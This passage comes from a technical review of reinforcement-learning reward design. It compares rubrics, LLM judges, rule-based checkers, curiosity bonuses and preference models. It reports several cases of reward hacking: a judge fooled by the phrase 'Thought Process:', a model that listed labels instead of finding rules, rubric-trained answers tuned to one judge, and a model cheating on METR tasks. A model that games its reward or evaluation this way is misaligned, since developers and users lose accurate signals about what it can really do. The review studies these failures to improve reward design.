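Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times did not include ranking the runs. The researchers took the "expert" ranking from the task's own score, which they also used to decide which policies were better. The study therefore shows that people can make good use of an accurate ranking, but it did not test whether experts would provide one.

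*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with a human judge. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of them. All the participants could see the total reward for each clip, but only six saw the coefficient.

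The rewards from those six led to landings on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% average has a reported standard error of 20 percentage points, which would result if one participant's reward always worked and the other four rewards never did. Participants with the coefficient still revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The task's default reward led to a landing on the pad every time.

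### Checks after training

Once a policy is trained, the first thing to measure is an outcome that doesn't come from the reward, like the ground-truth score in network defence. Muslimani and colleagues counted landings on the pad in 125 episodes per reward. They trained five times with each reward, saved five policies from each training run, and ran each policy for five episodes, so one lucky training run could not determine the result.

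If the policy does badly on this measure, the designer can compare its return with that of a good run, as with the scripted expert for learned testers. If the bad policy has the higher return, the reward is wrong. Otherwise the learning algorithm may be at fault. Readers can't make this comparison unless the paper reports returns. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied more closely, only three did.

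An outcome measure can have the same flaw as the reward it is used to check. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) notes that many driving rewards give the same fixed penalty for any collision, whether the car bumps something at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed. Counting collisions also ignores severity, so a car that hits one pedestrian does better on both measures than a car that scrapes two bollards. Using a different sensor to count collisions wouldn't help, because the designer chose a measure that treats all collisions alike.

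Watching rollouts can reveal outcomes that nobody thought to measure, as the human ratings of simulated walking did. But a person who watches 20 runs has about an 82% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one run out of 100. When something looks wrong, Knox and colleagues suggest writing out a version of the run that differs only in leaving out the bad behaviour, then comparing the total rewards of the two. If the original earns more, the reward function probably has a loophole.

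#### Other conditions and worst cases

The designer should also test the policy under conditions that played no part in choosing the reward. Muslimani and colleagues learned rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from runs with 19 cars, then trained and tested agents with all 552. This was a good test of whether the rewards suited other cars, but every race was on the same track.

Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and they point out that looking for loopholes by hand is impractical in complicated traffic. As a first step towards automatic checks, they suggest programs that generate dangerous scenarios. Such a program, like any learned tester, may find no crash simply because it searched badly.

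Averages can hide the worst results. In the Gran Turismo tests, agents trained on the default reward had an average lap time of 276.0 seconds, and those trained on one of the learned rewards were less than 1% slower, at 277.7. But the second group left more than twice as many laps unfinished, an average of 11 compared with 5. A risk measure based on the worst episodes would make such failures easier to see, but only if enough of them occur in the test.

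Checking for rare events takes a lot of testing. A sober teenager who crashes once per 75,000 km would crash on about one in 7,500 trips of 10 km. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, a designer would need about 22,500 such trips without a crash, under realistic conditions.

#### Runs that training discovers

A reward can match people's judgements on every run they thought to rank and still fail once an agent optimises it. This is the same problem as the correlation that breaks down when a policy moves away from ordinary behaviour. Suppose a driving reward has a coefficient of 1 because it correctly ranks four runs: arriving on time, arriving late, staying parked and crashing. If it also includes the kind of progress bonus that sent the bicycle agent in circles, the trained car learns to keep circling a roundabout.

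People would probably rank circling above crashing but below the other three runs, yet it earns the highest reward. With this fifth run, seven pairs are in the right order and three are in the wrong order, so the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.4. The designer could not have found this mismatch from the original four runs, however carefully people had ranked them.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends ranking a varied set of runs, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In its small grid world, scores from 12 runs agreed closely with scores from 1,200. A larger environment offers many more ways to behave, and the final policy may do something that no partly trained agent did. The designer can therefore repeat the check after training:

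1. Take the trained policy's highest-scoring runs, along with some ordinary and some poor ones.
2. Ask people to rank them together with the earlier runs, without showing them the rewards.
3. Look at every pair that the reward puts in the wrong order, starting with those where the outcomes differ most.
4. Revise the reward, repeat the checks that need no training, and train again.

A policy trained on the revised reward may exploit a different loophole, so the designer needs new runs in each round. The designer should hold back some test conditions until the end so that they remain an independent check.

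## Domain-specific rewards compared with generic ones

Experts spend a lot of time ranking runs and looking for new loopholes after every round of training. A generic reward takes less of their time because the same reward works for many tasks. Most recent comparisons between generic and domain-specific rewards use language models trained to answer medical questions, solve equations and fix software.

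### Four generic rewards

The simplest generic reward is a success flag, such as the 1 or 0 for the robot arm's attempt to hold the cube. A preference model is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score $R$, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

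If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. It reads the question and the answer and gives a rating, for example from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. The developer doesn't have to collect comparisons for the task, but the rating standards come from the judge's training.

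The fourth generic reward, a curiosity bonus, doesn't depend on the task. The agent trains a second model to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the prediction error. In a plain corridor, the predictions soon become accurate and the bonus fades, so the agent moves on to places it knows less well.

This curiosity bonus attracts agents to noise, a known weakness called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a screen shows black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 per step however long the agent watches. If the total reward is 10% curiosity and 90% task reward, watching earns 0.025 per step, and finishing the task earns 0.9 once. Without discounting, an agent that can watch for more than 36 steps earns more by watching than by finishing.

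*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative bonus based on how well the agent can predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. That output depends only on what the agent sees, so the bonus fades for a screen that shows only two pictures. A screen with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep producing a bonus.

### Tests, answer checkers and rubrics

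*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preference models and judges from rule-based rewards, often called verifiable rewards. For software, the rule is usually a test suite, made up of small programs that run the code and check whether it behaves as intended. For mathematics, it is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. Both give a pass-or-fail result, but someone has to supply tests or reference answers for each problem.

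Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that the best reward depends largely on what can be checked:

| What can be checked | Example | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are cheap to run | Writing a program from a description | Test results |
| Tests are expensive to run | Fixing a reported problem in a large project | Test results, with cheaper signals to help choose candidates |
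| The code cannot run by itself | Completing a fragment | Similarity to a reference, or the usefulness of the code the model looked up |
| Success is a good ranking | Finding the file that contains a bug | Quality of the ranking |
| Tests reveal little | Repairing a security flaw | Similarity to a known repair, or a learned judge |

Developers often reward similarity to a reference solution as well as test results, because passing every test is rare early in training. Masud and colleagues warn against letting such extras make up for failed tests. Suppose the reward is 0.4 for passing plus 0.6 times the similarity to the reference. A broken program with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.54, while a working program with a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.52. Rewarding similarity only when the tests pass fixes this error, but among working programs, the reward would still be higher for those that look more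 like the reference.

Tests and checkers are of little use when an answer can be good or bad in many ways. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight.

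One of the study's example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The table applies one set of the study's training weights to two invented answers. The first works through the formula and recommends giving all 780 mEq at once. The second recommends 150 and briefly explains why.

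| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's measurements | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the size of the deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
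| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer earns slightly more. However, the original wording of the calculation criterion also requires an answer to give the adjusted dose. A strict judge would therefore deny the dangerous answer credit for that criterion, lowering its reward to 0.38. The ranking depends on how carefully the judge reads this one criterion.

### Rubrics against general judges

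Gunjal and colleagues compared rewards based on rubrics with ratings from a judge that had no rubric. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. For the rubric-based reward, a judge read the rubric and gave a single rating, which worked better overall than adding up the weights of the criteria each answer met.

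| Reward in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the answer after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics for individual questions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowledge about the particular question, whether it is given as a reference answer or a rubric.

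However, HealthBench favours training with rubrics because it also scores answers against criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence because it is a multiple-choice science test that needs no rubric. On that test, training with rubrics improved on training with plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, much less than the largest gain on HealthBench, which was 31%.

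#### What happens with more optimisation

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked whether rising rubric scores meant better answers. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as judge, then had three leading models assess the results.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three assessors rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of all wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them, as with the criterion about the dose calculation. The HealthBench score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

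A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the three assessors used the rubrics, they preferred the medical model trained with this judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

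Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. Gunjal and colleagues earlier found that removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference to their test score, possibly because the model that wrote those criteria had not anticipated the important mistakes.

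General judges that played no part in training were a useful check, because they could penalise faults that the rubric didn't mention. But these results don't establish that a general judge is the better training reward, since Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting and no doctor compared the final answers.

The choice of judge also matters when the rubrics stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained with five judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best one, but giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring answers on which the judges disagreed did.

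### DeepSeek's choice of rules

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1, with rules that checked the final answer and the format. In its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company said it avoided learned reward models because they may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computing resources and complicates the process. It still used preference models when it trained R1 on general requests, where rules could not capture what people wanted.

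Later work mostly supports the first reason. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker gave 10.4% false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model in the same role gave 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. In one training run, the opening words of an answer could easily fool the judge, and 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

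The rules also have drawbacks. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers tend to reject more correct answers as the trained model gets stronger. Model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier to hack during training. The study recommends using rules where they are precise and complete, and otherwise having a model recheck the answers they reject. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a similar combination raised accuracy by 2.3 points but increased training time by about a quarter.

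Models can also hack rule-based rewards that check the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a general rule behind some labelled examples. The checker tested only whether their answer gave the right labels, so on up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. DeepSeek's choice made sense for mathematics, where the final answer is most of what matters and is easy to compare, but other rule-based rewards don't necessarily share that advantage.

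### What a 95% accurate checker accepts

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 140 accepted answers, or about 68%, are right. The proportion depends on how hard the problems are:

| Answers that are right | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
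|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |

If the errors are random, they harm training less than the table suggests. A right answer still earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so the model can learn which is better. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the average learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.9 here. In one experiment, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model collapsed with 30% reversed, so this tolerance varies.

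Errors that the model can trigger do far more damage, as with the car whose sensors missed every rear collision. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training used a correct checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested several deliberately faulty checkers and found that, as a checker's error increased, the damage grew 2.3 times as fast when it accepted wrong answers as when it rejected correct ones.

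#### Errors in evaluation

OpenAI published audits of coding benchmarks in February and July 2026. They don't measure how faulty tests affect training, but developers use the same kind of tests as rewards. The February audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the problems it didn't audit.

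The same benchmark's tests can also accept wrong solutions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program searched for wrong solutions that passed the tests and found one for 28.5% of the sampled problems.

How evaluators treat cheating can affect a model's score more than any difference between models. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A developer who used those scores as rewards would also have to decide how to score cheating, and that decision would affect what the model learned.

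### Expert labour and speed of learning

A general judge needs almost no expert labour at the start, while a preference model needs thousands of comparisons. For HealthBench, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Models can now write rubrics instead. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that models wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by people. This moves some of the work from writing criteria to writing good reference answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that generated rubrics often miss important qualities, overlap or reward the wrong thing, so experts still have to check them.

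A rubric can be cheap to use once it exists. In a small experiment from *Autorubric* (2026), judging answers against expert-curated criteria cost about \$12 for 50 training steps. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined.

The effect on speed of learning depends partly on the algorithm. Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates several answers to one question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are the same, the group provides no learning signal. With $G$ independent answers, each with a probability $p$ of success, a success flag is the same for the whole group with probability

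$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For eight answers, this is 43% at both $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, so easy questions waste as much effort as hard ones.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues addressed this with about 100 expert-graded examples in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). At the investment company Vanguard, they trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts explained why some rewrites found better documents than others, and the researchers turned these explanations into a rubric. The reward combined the rubric score with a graded measure of the search results. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a success flag, and two measures of search quality improved by up to 6% and 6.7%.

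Under the success flag, 18% of groups contained only failures. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 6.5%, about 75% of groups contained only successes. In that case, the dense reward may have helped mainly by separating good answers from slightly better ones, though the paper emphasises hard questions on which every attempt fails. The experiment doesn't show that 100 examples are enough where no answers are available, because its search measure relied on known answers. It also used general-knowledge questions instead of financial ones.

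The results from network defence showed that dense rewards don't always speed up learning. For language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which checkers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

### Transfer and bias towards known solutions

A judge or a preference model can score answers to questions that nobody has written a test for, so it is easier to reuse than a test suite, but its scores may be less accurate on unfamiliar answers. A test suite for one program is useless for another, although the skills a model learns from it may still transfer.

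Rubrics are somewhere in between. The gain on multiple-choice science questions suggests some skills carry over. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that on tasks unlike the training tasks, the gains from rubric rewards rose and then fell, much like the gains Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models. A developer who looks only at scores on the training tasks could miss the decline.

A model's benchmark score can rise even when the reward teaches it nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The model may have seen the test questions before, and training may also have strengthened habits it already had. The effect largely disappeared in other model families. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so evidence from other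 families would be valuable.

Rewards based on reference answers can also keep a model from finding new solutions. Rewarding similarity to a reference does this most directly. A test that rejects correct programs has the same effect, and a rubric may encode one expert's preferred approach. For example, a doctor with a good reason to give a different dose would lose credit under the rubric for acidic blood. Outcome tests avoid much of this bias if they measure only the result.

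Generic rewards can also favour the familiar. A preference model learns from answers that people have seen and could understand, so it may undervalue a better but unusual solution. A curiosity bonus favours the unfamiliar, but it rewards useless discoveries as well as useful ones.

### Finding the cause of a bad reward

Engineers can usually find out why a domain-specific reward was given. They can rerun a failed test, or see which criterion a judge credited and ask an expert whether the judge was right. A single score from a preference model or a general judge is harder to investigate, although a judge can also give a written explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 9 of 11 coding tasks with exploitable tests were repaired automatically, for \$3.60.

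People can read a reward and still not notice what is missing from it. The rubrics that made answers longer and less accurate were readable. To make learned judges easier to study, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and tracked when models began to exploit them. Like planting faults in a system to test a search for failures, this can show whether a method detects the planted biases, but real judges may have others.

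Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on answers from the model being trained, at both the start and the end of training. This makes sense for both domain-specific and generic rewards, as does ranking new runs after training.

### Sutton's argument for general methods

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power are the most effective in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods built on human knowledge made progress at first, but search and learning overtook them by continuing to improve with more computation. Sutton's argument, when applied to rewards, supports Knox and colleagues' advice to specify outcomes, not methods.

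A success flag also encodes domain knowledge, because someone has to write the test that sets it. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is mathematically a rubric with one criterion. Calling the flag generic can hide the work of writing that criterion, and the February audit found how often such work goes wrong. The knowledge in a preference model is even less visible because it is spread over thousands of people's choices.

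Sutton's examples are about how a program finds solutions, so they count most strongly against rewards that prescribe a method and are much less relevant to how to define a good result. R1-Zero is consistent with both sides of the argument, because DeepSeek let a general learning algorithm find its own ways of reasoning but trained it with reference answers and rules for checking them.

For a particular task, the choice between generic and domain-specific rewards depends on conditions like these:

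| Consideration | A generic reward does better when | A domain-specific reward does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labour | Experts are unavailable, or the tasks keep changing | Experts can write tests, reference answers or criteria that many training runs reuse |
| Speed of learning | The agent sometimes succeeds without help, or a curiosity bonus can guide it through a world with little noise | Most attempts get the same success flag, and experts can measure the differences between them |
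| Transfer | One model must handle many kinds of request | The model will be used on tasks close to those in training |
| New solutions | Good solutions may look unlike any known one, and a success flag can recognise them | Few correct answers exist, or tests accept any working solution |
| Reward hacking | Important faults are hard to list in advance, and training stops before the model exploits the judge | Rules check the intended result and rarely accept wrong answers |
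| Ease of audit | People can easily observe whether the agent succeeded | Someone needs to trace a reward to a particular test or criterion |
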